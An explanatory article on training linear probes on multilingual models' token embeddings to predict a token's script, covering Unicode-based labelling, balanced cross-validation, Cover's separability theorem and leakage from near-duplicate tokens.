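# Linear probes of token embeddings: reading script and language from multilingual models

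## What are token embeddings, and what does it mean to probe them?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It computes only with numbers, so text has to be turned into numbers first. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, single characters or symbols) from a fixed vocabulary. A table then maps each token to a list of numbers, or vector, called the token embedding. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors, after the model has been trained, to test whether the vectors alone are enough to predict some property of the token.

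*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) applied this technique to the embeddings of highly multilingual models. For most tokens, the probes were tested on predicting the main script of the token's letters, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Hangul. They averaged 99% accuracy on one model and 93% on another, although neither model receives a token's letters as input.

The first of these models belongs to the XLM-RoBERTa family from Facebook AI. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-RoBERTa on web text in 100 languages by hiding tokens and having the model predict them. It is an encoder, which turns text into vectors but does not write text. *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (Goyal, Du and colleagues, 2021) later added versions with 3.5 billion (XL) and 10.7 billion (XXL) parameters,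 the adjustable numbers inside a network. The second model belongs to the mT5 family from Google Research. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) trained this family on web text in 101 languages, in sizes from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. mT5 has a decoder as well as an encoder, so it can write text, and it was trained to reconstruct short stretches missing from its input.

### From a sentence to rows of a table

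*Multilingual Named Entity Recognition*, a chapter in an O'Reilly textbook, runs the sentence "Jack Sparrow loves New York!" through XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer. The tokenizer splits the sentence into eight tokens, each with a number, and adds markers for the start (number 0) and end (number 2) of the text.

| Token | ▁Jack | ▁Spar | row | ▁love | s | ▁New | ▁York | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
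| Number | 21763 | 37456 | 15555 | 5161 | 7 | 2356 | 5753 | 38 |

The low bar stands for a space, which lets the tokenizer reconstruct the original text. "Jack", "New" and "York" are single tokens, while "Sparrow" and "loves" are each split into two. This is subword tokenization, a compromise between whole words and single characters. A vocabulary of whole words would never be complete, and a vocabulary of single characters would turn every text into a very long sequence and give the model little to store about each entry. Models for one language typically had 32,000 to 65,000 tokens when Wen-Yi and Mimno compared them; XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 have about 250,000 each, to cover a hundred languages. Many of these tokens are recognizable words; Wen-Yi and Mimno found 48% of XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary and 40% of mT5's in a set of multilingual dictionaries.

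After this step the letters are gone. The model receives the list 0, 21763, 37456 and so on, and uses each number as an address in the embedding matrix, E. This table has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns. In the smallest XLM-RoBERTa, V is about 250,000 and d is 768, so for "▁love" the model fetches row 5161 and gets 768 numbers. Written as algebra, the embedding of token i is

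eᵢ = xᵢᵀE

where xᵢ is a column of V zeros with a single 1 in place i. The multiplication does nothing except pick out the row.

The model receives a token's number but never its spelling, and nothing in the number 15555 indicates that its token is made up of the letters r, o and w. If someone shuffled the rows of E and renumbered the tokens to match, the model would compute exactly what it did before. The contents of the rows come from training, which adjusts them together with all the other parameters until the model predicts text well. So if a row reveals its token's script, that information came from training.

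### One vector for every text

The XLM-RoBERTa README, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale (XLM-RoBERTa)*, shows another sentence, "Hello world!", encoded as 35378, 8999 and 38 between the same two markers, with 38 again standing for the exclamation mark. A token's embedding is the same in every text, so the model fetches the same row for the exclamation mark here as it did after "New York".

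Two languages can therefore share a row of the embedding matrix. Wen-Yi and Mimno give the example of "war", which is a noun in English and a verb in German but has one row for both uses.

The layers above the embeddings resolve such cases. Each layer mixes information from the surrounding positions into the vector at each position, producing vectors called hidden states. The hidden state for "war" in an English sentence about Napoleon will differ from the one in a German sentence about yesterday's weather. For the large XLM-RoBERTa, which has 24 layers, the README's code returns 25 sets of vectors, counting the embedding layer as layer 0. Much of the research on probing concerns the later sets. A probe of token embeddings tests only what the model has stored about a token before it uses any surrounding text.

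### The probe

Belinkov (2021) describes the general method in *Probing Classifiers*. A trained model f produces a representation f_l(x) of an input x at layer l. Researchers then train a second, much smaller model g to predict a property z from that representation, using examples with known values of z and leaving f unchanged. Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, the vectors that language software used before hidden states were available. Probing the rows of E is therefore close to the oldest form of the method.

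Here x is a token, its representation is the row e, and g is logistic regression. Suppose the question is whether a token is in Latin script, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The probe has a weight for each of the d columns, collected in a vector w, and one further number b. It multiplies each entry of e by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. This gives a score, w·e + b, which a squashing function turns into a probability:

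p(y = 1 | e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. Large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. The probe predicts "Latin" whenever the score is above 0.

Training means finding the w and b that make the following loss as small as possible over n labelled tokens:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

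Each token adds to the sum, and it adds more the less probability the probe gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake adds far more than a hesitant one. The last term is the L2 penalty, which increases with the size of the weights and is scaled by λ, a value the researcher sets. The penalty matters even when the classes are easy to tell apart. If some w and b already put every token on the correct side, doubling both makes every probability more extreme and the sum smaller, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever.

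Geometrically, each embedding is a point in d-dimensional space, and w is a direction in that space. The score depends only on how far the point lies along that direction. The points with a score of 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3 and a hyperplane in general. Two groups of tokens are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one group entirely on one side and the other group entirely on the other.

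Points are easier to separate in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate d + 1 points under any two-class labelling, even a random one, as long as the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. XLM-RoBERTa-XL has d = 2,560, so a linear probe could fit arbitrary labels for 2,561 of its tokens. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on tokens that weren't used to train it. The 99% accuracy that Wen-Yi and Mimno report for linearly separating categories is measured on such held-out tokens, a few of which still fall on the wrong side.

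### An example in two dimensions

A toy model has d = 2 and six invented tokens, three in Latin script and three in Cyrillic. With λ = 0.15, training the probe gives w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0.7, rounded to one decimal place.

| Token | Script | Embedding | Score | p(Latin) | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brelo | Latin | (3, 1) | 2.7 | 0.94 | Latin |
| fremb | Latin | (1, 3) | 2.7 | 0.94 | Latin |
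| zaft | Latin | (−1.5, −1.5) | −0.8 | 0.31 | Cyrillic (wrong) |
| жулп | Cyrillic | (−3, −1) | −1.3 | 0.21 | Cyrillic |
| щемр | Cyrillic | (−1, −3) | −1.3 | 0.21 | Cyrillic |
| дволо | Cyrillic | (−1, −1) | −0.3 | 0.43 | Cyrillic |

For "brelo", the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 = 2.7. The probability of Latin is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.7)), or 0.94, so the probe classifies the token correctly. The token adds −log 0.94, about 0.06, to the sum in the loss. For "zaft", the score is 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.7 = −0.8. The probability of Latin is 0.31, so the probe misclassifies this Latin token as Cyrillic, which adds about 1.17 to the sum.

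The direction w points up and to the right, and the boundary is the line where the two coordinates add up to −1.4. The misclassified token, "zaft", lies inside the triangle formed by the three Cyrillic tokens, so any straight line with all three on one side has "zaft" on that side too. The six tokens are therefore not linearly separable, and no line classifies more than five of them correctly.

### Why a straight boundary

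A more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, could bend its boundary around "zaft" and get all six right. But it would only have learned where that one token lies, which would not help it classify the next Latin token. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that a large probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its high score reflects the probe more than the vectors. Larger probes also need more training data. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, as they should, while non-linear probes did well on both.

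Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov also reports, disagree with this reasoning. They hold that a probe should estimate how much information the representation contains about the property, and that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate. This is a serious position for hidden states, but it is not much use for token embeddings, because the answer is known in advance. As long as no two rows of E are identical, each row identifies its token, and the token determines the script. All the information about script is therefore present even if the rows are random numbers, and a flexible enough probe trained on every token could recover it as a lookup table would.

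A linear probe tests how the embedding vectors are arranged. If a direction fitted on some tokens also separates Latin tokens from the rest in a set not used for fitting, then the Latin tokens' embeddings share something that the others lack. A low score proves little, because the embeddings could still be organized by script in a way that no hyperplane can capture. For example, Latin tokens might form several tight clusters with Cyrillic tokens in between.

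### Why the embedding layer

Wen-Yi and Mimno give two reasons for studying a layer that most research passes over. One is its size, since the embedding layer often makes up a large part of all the parameters in a model. Multiplying a vocabulary of 250,000 by the widths that Conneau and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues report for XLM-RoBERTa gives these approximate shares:

| Version | Width d | Parameters in E | All parameters | Share |
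|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 768 | 192 million | 270 million | 71% |
| Large | 1,024 | 256 million | 550 million | 47% |
| XL | 2,560 | 640 million | 3.5 billion | 18% |
| XXL | 4,096 | 1.02 billion | 10.7 billion | 10% |

Multilingual BERT, an older model for 104 languages, is similar to the smaller versions, with 92 million parameters in its embedding and 86 million in its layers (*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, 2023). The argument from size is strong for small multilingual models but weakens as they grow, because the layers grow faster than the table. At the XL scale, where the main probing results come from, the table holds under a fifth of the model's parameters.

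A large embedding table is a good use of parameters, at least in small models. Conneau and colleagues trained models of equal total size on 100 languages and varied the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000, making the layers narrower to make room for the larger table. Average accuracy on a test of cross-lingual inference rose by 2.8%.

The other reason, which holds at any size, is that each row of E belongs to a string that a person can read. A hidden state belongs to a position in a particular text, so anyone who probes hidden states must first choose texts and run the model on them. Probing embeddings requires neither step, because the vocabulary is a finite list and the vectors are stored in the model's files. For a property such as script, the correct label can come from the token's own characters.

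## How is a token given a Unicode category or a script?

Training a probe takes thousands of labelled tokens, too many to label by hand. Wen-Yi and Mimno took their labels from Unicode, the standard that gives every character in computer text a number, a name and a set of properties. The non-profit Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, released the current version, 18.0, in September 2026. It contains 172,808 characters.

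### The majority rule

Wen-Yi and Mimno assign a category to each character in a token, then give the token the category that most of its characters have. The category of a letter (Unicode class L) is the writing system in its Unicode name. For example, "a" is named LATIN SMALL LETTER A, so its category is LATIN. Any other character's category is its broad Unicode class, such as punctuation (P), number (N) or symbol (S), which includes emoji.

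In "doesn't", six characters are Latin letters and the apostrophe is punctuation, so the token is LATIN. The Japanese token 日本の ("Japanese") has two kanji, which are characters borrowed from Chinese, followed by の, from the hiragana syllabary. The Unicode names of kanji begin with CJK, for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while の is named HIRAGANA LETTER NO. Two of the three characters are CJK, so the token is CJK. In many tokens, all the characters belong to the same category. Wen-Yi and Mimno's poster about the study shows 7744 as a number, ✅ as a symbol, 王者 as CJK and クシ as KATAKANA, the other Japanese syllabary.

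The majority rule requires no knowledge of any language, and it gives a string the same label in every model's vocabulary. However, the label doesn't record the size of the majority. A third of 日本の is hiragana, but it gets the same CJK label as 王者, which is all kanji.

### Unicode's own properties

The rule merges two properties that are separate in Unicode. One is the General Category, a two-letter code whose first letter gives the class. For example, Ll is a lowercase letter, Nd is a decimal digit, and Mn is a mark that sits on another character without taking up space of its own. The classes are letters (L), marks (M), numbers (N), punctuation (P), symbols (S), separators such as the space (Z), and everything else, including control characters (C).

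The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) defines the other property, Script. Every character has exactly one Script value. If people regularly use a character in only one script, or mostly in one, that script is its value. Of the remaining characters, nonspacing marks are Inherited, meaning they take the script of the character they follow, and the rest are Common, including commas, most emoji and the digits 0 to 9. A third special value, Unknown, covers code points that have no character yet.

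A character classified as "Common" may occur with almost every script or with only two. If the list of scripts is short, a further property, Script_Extensions, gives it. The Arabic comma, for example, is Common, but its Script_Extensions list contains Arabic and six other scripts. The Unicode Consortium describes both properties in the same terms in version 18.0.

Many tools report scripts as four-letter codes from the international standard ISO 15924, such as Latn for Latin, Cyrl for Cyrillic and Zyyy for Common. The codes mostly match Unicode's scripts one to one, but librarians also use them to catalogue books, so the standard has extra codes for varieties such as Fraktur, the old German style of Latin type. Other codes stand for a mixture of scripts, such as Jpan for Japanese. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UAX #24, Unicode Script Property*, the draft for version 18.0, adds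 an explanation of these codes.

For an ordinary letter, all of these properties agree. The other characters in this table are harder to place:

| Character | Unicode name | General Category | Script | Script_Extensions | Category under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | LATIN SMALL LETTER A | Ll | Latin | Latin | LATIN |
| ◌ี | THAI CHARACTER SARA II | Mn | Thai | Thai | M |
| ー | KATAKANA-HIRAGANA PROLONGED SOUND MARK | Lm | Common | Hiragana, Katakana | KATAKANA, or a category of its own |
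| Ａ | FULLWIDTH LATIN CAPITAL LETTER A | Lu | Latin | Latin | LATIN or FULLWIDTH |
| ९ | DEVANAGARI DIGIT NINE | Nd | Devanagari | Devanagari and three others | N |
| ، | ARABIC COMMA | Po | Common | Arabic and six others | P |
| ▁ | LOWER ONE EIGHTH BLOCK | So | Common | Common | S |

### Where labels can go wrong

Wen-Yi and Mimno don't explain in the paper how their code treats marks, ties or incomplete characters. The rule they state affects all three cases, and a different reading of it would often change a token's label.

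Marks probably affect the most tokens. In Thai and most scripts of India, many vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant, which Unicode classes as marks. The Thai word มี ("have"), which is among the mT5 tokens that Wen-Yi and Mimno translate, has one letter and one vowel sign. Taken literally, the rule counts one character as THAI and one as M. The very common word ที่ has one letter, one vowel sign and one tone mark, so the rule would label it M, although all three characters are Thai. A program could avoid this by using the Script property, or by taking the writing system from every character name that includes one, since the names of Thai vowel signs also begin with THAI.

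The Japanese long-vowel mark, ー, is a letter whose Unicode name contains two writing systems. A program that takes the first word of the name would put it in a category called KATAKANA-HIRAGANA. ヨーロッパ ("Europe") would still count as mostly katakana, because it has four katakana characters and one long-vowel mark, but コーヒー ("coffee") has two of each, so the categories tie. The Script property doesn't break the tie, because the mark's value is Common. Script_Extensions does, because all four characters can occur in katakana and only two of them in hiragana.

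Character names are an unreliable guide to script in other cases too. East Asian text sometimes contains wide versions of Latin letters, designed to line up with Chinese characters, and their names begin with FULLWIDTH rather than LATIN. The raised ª of Spanish and Portuguese abbreviations is a letter with the Script value Latin, but its name, FEMININE ORDINAL INDICATOR, doesn't include a script. *GlotScript* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2023) gives the lack of a script in some names as a reason not to identify scripts by name, and adds that even when a name includes a script, the wording doesn't consistently match the ISO codes.

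The low bar that stands for a space is a symbol. If it is counted, "▁a" is a tie between S and LATIN, and the same happens to every one-letter word with a space before it. Python's standard counting tool lists tied categories in the order they first appeared, so a program that took the top entry would label all these words as symbols. Removing the bar before counting prevents this. Wen-Yi and Mimno don't say in their poster whether they removed it. Their example of a token that starts with the bar and continues with {"_ is labelled as punctuation, but it would get that label with or without the bar, because most of its characters are punctuation.

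Some tokens aren't made of whole characters. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, の takes up three bytes, and a tokenizer that works on bytes can have a token for just the first two. Such a token has no script, and software usually displays it as �, the replacement character, which Unicode classes as a symbol. Wen-Yi and Mimno note that almost all tokens are valid text in practice, so these cases hardly matter for their results.

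Vocabulary files pose a more serious problem for anyone who extends the method to other models. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2, like many later ones, stores each byte as a printable stand-in character. For example, の becomes "ãģ®", which is two Latin letters and a symbol, and a space becomes "Ġ", another Latin letter. Applying the majority rule without first decoding the tokens would label much of the world's text as Latin.

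The probes for XLM-RoBERTa average 99% accuracy on held-out tokens. No classifier can predict random labeling errors, so at most about 1% of the test labels can be wrong at random. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. If every Thai token with many vowel signs were put in a category for marks, the Thai probe would train mainly on the remaining Thai tokens, and it could score very well even though the Thai category was incomplete.

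### GlotScript

Kargaran and colleagues built GlotScript to identify scripts in general, but researchers can also use it to label tokens. It looks up the Script value of each character, converts it to an ISO 15924 code and calculates each script's share of the string. It then returns the main script, its share and the full breakdown. One example on the *GlotScript* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is the sentence これは日本人です ("this is a Japanese person"), which has five hiragana characters and three kanji. GlotScript returns Hira as the main script, with a share of 0.625, and lists Hani, the code for Chinese characters, at 0.375.

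GlotScript's output also includes a flag for ties. In an example from Kargaran and colleagues, a string has two musical symbols and two cuneiform signs. GlotScript returns cuneiform as the main script, with a share of 0.5, and sets the flag to true. A researcher can then drop the token or assign it a script by a stated rule. Researchers can also use the shares to keep only tokens that are, say, at least 90% in one script and see whether a probe's accuracy changes.

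GlotScript handles marks better than the literal majority rule does, but it merges numbers, punctuation and most symbols into Zyyy. The next table compares the rule with a majority vote over Script values, the property on which GlotScript relies:

| Token | Characters | Majority rule as stated | Majority of Script values |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't | 6 Latin letters, 1 punctuation mark | LATIN | Latin |
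| 日本の | 2 kanji, 1 hiragana | CJK | Han |
| 7744 | 4 digits | N | Common |
| ✅ | 1 symbol | S | Common |
| มี | 1 Thai letter, 1 Thai vowel sign | tie: THAI and M | Thai |
| コーヒー | 2 katakana, 2 long-vowel marks | tie, unless ー counts as katakana | tie: Katakana and Common |
| ▁a | 1 symbol, 1 Latin letter | tie: S and LATIN | tie: Latin and Common |

Neither column is right for every token. A new study would probably get the safest labels by combining them. It would remove the bar, ignore Common and Inherited characters in any token that contains other characters, take the Script value of the majority, and use the General Category only for tokens such as 7744 and ✅ that have no script of their own. This would resolve all three ties in the table but leave true mixtures, such as a token with one kanji and one hiragana character, which a researcher could exclude.

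### Why scripts and not languages

Wen-Yi and Mimno study how models represent languages, but they label tokens by script because many tokens don't belong to a single language. For example, "war" is a word in both English and German. The token "beholde", shown on their poster, is a Danish and Norwegian verb meaning "keep" and also the beginning of the English word "beholder", but its label is LATIN in either case.

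Dictionaries would not have given most tokens a language label, because the ones that Wen-Yi and Mimno used cover less than half of either vocabulary (47.78% for XLM-RoBERTa, 39.93% for mT5). Many of the words that a dictionary does contain belong to several languages, but Wen-Yi and Mimno recorded only one language for each word in their lists of translated tokens. For example, they list "Amerika" as Malay, though it is also German, and 英国 ("England") as Chinese, though it is written the same way in Japanese.

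One drawback of using scripts as labels is that they match languages very unevenly. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Latin and Arabic scripts each serve hundreds or even thousands of languages. Hangul is used almost entirely for Korean. Some languages also use more than one script. Japanese uses four: kanji, hiragana, katakana and some Latin letters. Wikipedia's *ISO 15924* gives the example of Serbian, which has two scripts that web pages can distinguish with the tags sr-Cyrl and sr-Latn. Turkish changed from Arabic script to Latin.

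The category therefore determines what a probe tests. A HANGUL probe comes close to a test for Korean. A LATIN probe groups English, Swahili and Vietnamese tokens together, so it could score perfectly even if the model didn't distinguish those languages at all. Japanese tokens fall into several categories, including CJK, which also contains Chinese tokens. Wen-Yi and Mimno say their results show that embeddings encode language, but their labels support that claim only for scripts used by one language. Testing the claim for other scripts requires experiments that hold the script fixed and vary the language.

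GlotScript also includes a resource that lists the scripts each language uses. Kargaran and colleagues compiled it by merging four existing collections covering more than 7,000 languages. They treat a script as "core" for a language if at least two of three consolidated sources list it, or if the only source with information on the language lists it. Scripts with weaker support are "auxiliary". For Turkish, Latin is core, while Arabic, Cyrillic and Greek are auxiliary. This division keeps rare cases of romanization, writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, out of the core set. For example, one source listed Latin for Farsi, although Farsi speakers don't use it widely.

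The table can be used to rule out languages, but not to choose among all those that share a script. Counting how often each token occurs in text from each language could narrow the choice, but the counts would only be as good as the text's language labels. Kargaran and colleagues found serious errors in the labels of mC4, the web text used to train mT5. They drew 1,000 sentences for each language and checked whether each sentence's main script was a core script of that language. On average, 91.7% of sentences passed. Among the sentences labelled as Welsh, however, 603 were in Greek script and only 367 in Latin. The Greek-script sentences turned out to be Modern Greek, so token counts from this sample would wrongly associate Greek words with Welsh. For Marathi, an Indian language written in Devanagari, only 116 of the 1,000 sentences were in the right script.

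## How are balanced datasets and cross-validation set up?

If a researcher trained a probe for a rare script on the whole labeled vocabulary, its accuracy would mean very little. Suppose a script has 1,250 of a vocabulary's 250,000 tokens. A classifier that labels every token as outside the script would be 99.5% accurate, which is higher than the 99.24% average that Wen-Yi and Mimno report for XLM-RoBERTa-XL.

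Each category has its own balanced dataset, with equally many tokens inside and outside the category, so that guessing scores 50%. Ten-fold cross-validation then splits the dataset into ten parts, or folds, and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other nine. Every token is therefore tested exactly once, by a probe that wasn't trained on it.

### The procedure

The full procedure looks like this for an invented Hangul category of 600 tokens:

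1. Take all 600 Hangul tokens. These are the positives.
2. Draw 600 tokens from the other categories. These are the negatives.
3. Look up the 1,200 embeddings in the model's files.
4. Divide the tokens at random into ten folds, each with 60 positives and 60 negatives.
5. Set one fold aside. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each column over the other 1,080 tokens, then scale all the vectors by subtracting the means and dividing by the deviations.
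6. Fit the weights w and the number b on the 1,080 training tokens.
7. Classify the 120 tokens in the fold set aside, and record the share that the probe gets right.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for the other nine folds, and average the ten results.
9. Do the same for every other category, and average over categories.

Wen-Yi and Mimno specify logistic regression, balanced datasets and ten-fold cross-validation. They don't say how they sampled the negative examples, how strong a regularization penalty they used or whether they scaled the vectors. They also don't give a minimum category size or say whether the probes used each model's whole vocabulary or only the tokens both models share. They call XLM-RoBERTa-XL's accuracy "significantly higher" for most categories without naming a statistical test or giving a margin of error. Their code is public, so anyone repeating the study can check it for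 these settings.

Scaling matters because the L2 penalty grows with the square of the weights. If one model's embeddings are ten times as large as another's, its probe can produce the same scores with weights a tenth of the size and a penalty a hundred times smaller. The same λ would then constrain the probe on the smaller embeddings far more. Embedding matrices also have different centres. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) measured the length of the average embedding in six models and got 21.99 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 0.19 for Qwen3-32B. Subtracting the column means removes these offsets.

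The means and standard deviations should come from the training folds alone, so that the test tokens don't affect the fit. λ should also be chosen without the test fold, for example by a second round of cross-validation inside the nine training folds. Trying several values and reporting the best test score would overstate how well the probe performs.

### Choosing the negatives

The simplest way to get negatives is to draw them at random from the rest of the vocabulary, but common scripts then dominate the sample. Latin is probably the largest category in both vocabularies. Wen-Yi and Mimno don't give its share for either model, but they found that much of the overlap between the vocabularies of six models is Latin. If half of the negatives are Latin, a probe for Hangul could reach 75% accuracy by detecting Latin and labeling everything else "Hangul". It would get all 600 positives and 300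 of the 600 negatives right without distinguishing Hangul from Thai or Cyrillic.

An error is harder to notice when it is confined to a small category. Suppose a probe labels every CJK token as Hangul but classifies all other tokens correctly. If CJK tokens make up 3% of the negatives, only 18 of the 1,200 answers are wrong and the accuracy is 98.5%.

One alternative is to stratify the negatives, drawing the same number from each of the other categories. With 20 other categories, that means 30 tokens from each. Another is to draw all the negatives from a single category that the probe might confuse with Hangul. The table shows how the two faulty probes would score under each scheme:

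| Negatives | Probe that answers "Hangul" for anything not Latin | Probe that takes CJK for Hangul |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random (half Latin, 3% CJK) | 75% | 98.5% |
| 30 from each of 20 categories | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 600 from CJK | 50% | 50% |

Stratifying exposes the first fault but barely affects the second, because CJK is still only one of 20 categories. Its drawbacks are that some scripts may have fewer than 30 tokens and that the result no longer estimates how well the probe would do on a typical vocabulary token. Under any scheme, breaking down the errors by category would show which scripts the probe confuses.

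XLM-RoBERTa-XL's average balanced accuracy of 99.24% means that the probe misclassified at most 1.52% of the negatives. A probe that only detected Latin could reach that score only if nearly all the negatives were Latin, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain the result. The probe could still be confusing the target script with one rare script. For mT5-XL, which averaged 93.32%, the errors could cover up to 13.36% of the negatives, which could include every token from several scripts.

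A single multi-class probe avoids choosing negatives altogether. It has a weight vector w_k and a number b_k for each of K categories, and it turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y = k | e) = exp(w_k·e + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j·e + b_j)

The probe then assigns each token to one of the categories, and a table of true against predicted categories shows, for example, that it labeled 40 Hangul tokens as CJK. The categories still differ in size, so the researcher should either train on an equal number of tokens from each category or compute the accuracy for each category and average the results. With 20 categories of equal size, random guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

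The multi-class score, however, measures something slightly different. If the tokens of three scripts lie along a line, with Greek on the left, Hangul in the middle and Latin on the right, no single cut separates Hangul from the other two, so a binary Hangul probe must misclassify some tokens. A multi-class probe can classify them all correctly because it can use two cuts, one on each side of Hangul. Binary probes are therefore the stricter test of whether one direction in the embedding space marks a script, while a multi-class probe better shows how the scripts are arranged.

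### Cover's theorem and why training accuracy is uninformative

A linear probe in about 2,000 dimensions has far more adjustable numbers than the Hangul example has training tokens. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. For n points and m adjustable numbers (d weights plus b, so m = d + 1), the count is

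C(n, m) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose m−1) ]

where (n−1 choose i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of n − 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three of them lie on one line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of n points that some hyperplane separates, and add a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two separable ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so C(n, m−1) of the old labellings count double. Hence

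C(n+1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m−1)

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with two classes, so the chance that a random labelling is separable is C(n, m)/2ⁿ. This equals the chance of getting fewer than m heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when n is no larger than m, and one half when n is 2m. The earlier toy example had six tokens in two dimensions, so n = 6 and m = 3, and a line can separate 32 of the 64 possible labellings. It cannot separate the actual labelling, with "zaft" among the Cyrillic tokens.

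For the Hangul probe, n is 1,080 and m is about 2,001, so every labelling of the training tokens is separable and perfect training accuracy would be no evidence about script. But at 4,002 training tokens only half of all random labellings are separable, and at 4,402 only about one in a billion is. So for a very large category such as LATIN, separating the training set would itself be informative.

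*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training data put it in different classes. With 1,080 training tokens in 2,000 dimensions, every held-out token in general position is ambiguous, so the training labels alone don't determine a single answer on the test fold.

A probe can still do well on the test fold for two reasons that Cover explicitly leaves out of the calculation. Points of one class may bunch together, and the fitting method may tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. The L2 penalty has roughly this second effect, because keeping the weights small tends to keep the boundary far from both classes. If Hangul embeddings bunch together, such a boundary will also put most new Hangul tokens on the right side. With random labels, the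 same procedure scores about 50% on unseen tokens.

In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) extend Cover's result to labels that depend on the vectors and to classes of unequal size. They prove that both changes make separation easier for vectors drawn from a normal distribution. With random labels, the data stop being separable at about two points per dimension if the classes are equal, and at nearly four if nine tenths of the labels fall in one class. An unbalanced training set would therefore make a perfect fit even easier to obtain by chance.

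### Leakage through near-duplicate tokens

Held-out accuracy is informative only if the test tokens aren't near-duplicates of training tokens, and subword vocabularies contain many near-duplicates. Most tokenizers store a word once with a leading space and once without. They often have separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE". According to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), one word can have up to six entries.

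Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, counted near-duplicate tokens in the vocabularies of several language models. They treated tokens as equivalent if they differ only in spaces, capitals or a plural ending. The rates ranged from 35% for Llama 1 and 2 to 46% for Claude 2.1. These rates seem to leave out one token from each group of near duplicates and count only the extra copies, because the paper gives a rate of 41% for an artificial vocabulary in which 70% of the original entries have a duplicate. If so, the share of tokens with at least one near duplicate is higher than these rates.

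If two tokens for the same word have similar embeddings, a random split leaks information. Suppose "▁서울" and "서울" (both "Seoul") are among the 600 Hangul positives. When one is in the test fold, the other is in the training folds about 90% of the time. A probe that has fitted the training token may classify the test token correctly just because the two vectors are close, even if it would fail on an unrelated Korean word.

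*Kronecker Embeddings* gives evidence that near-duplicates lie close together. Shravan proposes replacing the learned embedding matrix with vectors computed from each token's bytes, and first examined the learned embeddings of six public models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The test used 20 English words in four groups, such as "run", "runs", "running", "runner" and "ran". For each word, Shravan subtracted the average embedding from each embedding in the matrix and found the five nearest other tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A neighbour counted as a typographic variant if it matched the original word when space markers, capitals and punctuation at either end were ignored.

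On average, 46% of the neighbours were typographic variants, against almost none in random matrices of the same shape. The share varied between models:

| Model | Variants among the five nearest tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% |

Some of the 20 words are split into several tokens. Shravan averaged the vectors of those tokens, which distorted the results for two of the four groups. In the other two groups, about two thirds of the neighbours were variants of the word. DeepSeek-V3's five nearest tokens to "run" were all other forms of "run", but did not include "running" or "runner".

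This is good evidence that a random split puts very similar vectors on both sides, at least for English words. It doesn't show how much this raises a script probe's accuracy, because Shravan trained no classifier and tested neither XLM-RoBERTa nor mT5. The only hint for those two models is in the examples of neighbours that Wen-Yi and Mimno print, where the first neighbour listed for "Comment" is "Comments" in both.

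Schäfer and colleagues give a reason why such vectors converge. They trained a small model on text in which every token had an exact twin and either of the two appeared with equal probability. The twins started from different random vectors but occurred in the same contexts, so they received similar updates. After training, their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 and was higher for frequent tokens. Real near-duplicates, such as a word and its capitalized form, are less alike, since the capitalized form tends to start a sentence or be part of a name. When Schäfer and colleagues merged real near-duplicates in a vocabulary, the model's predictions generally got worse.

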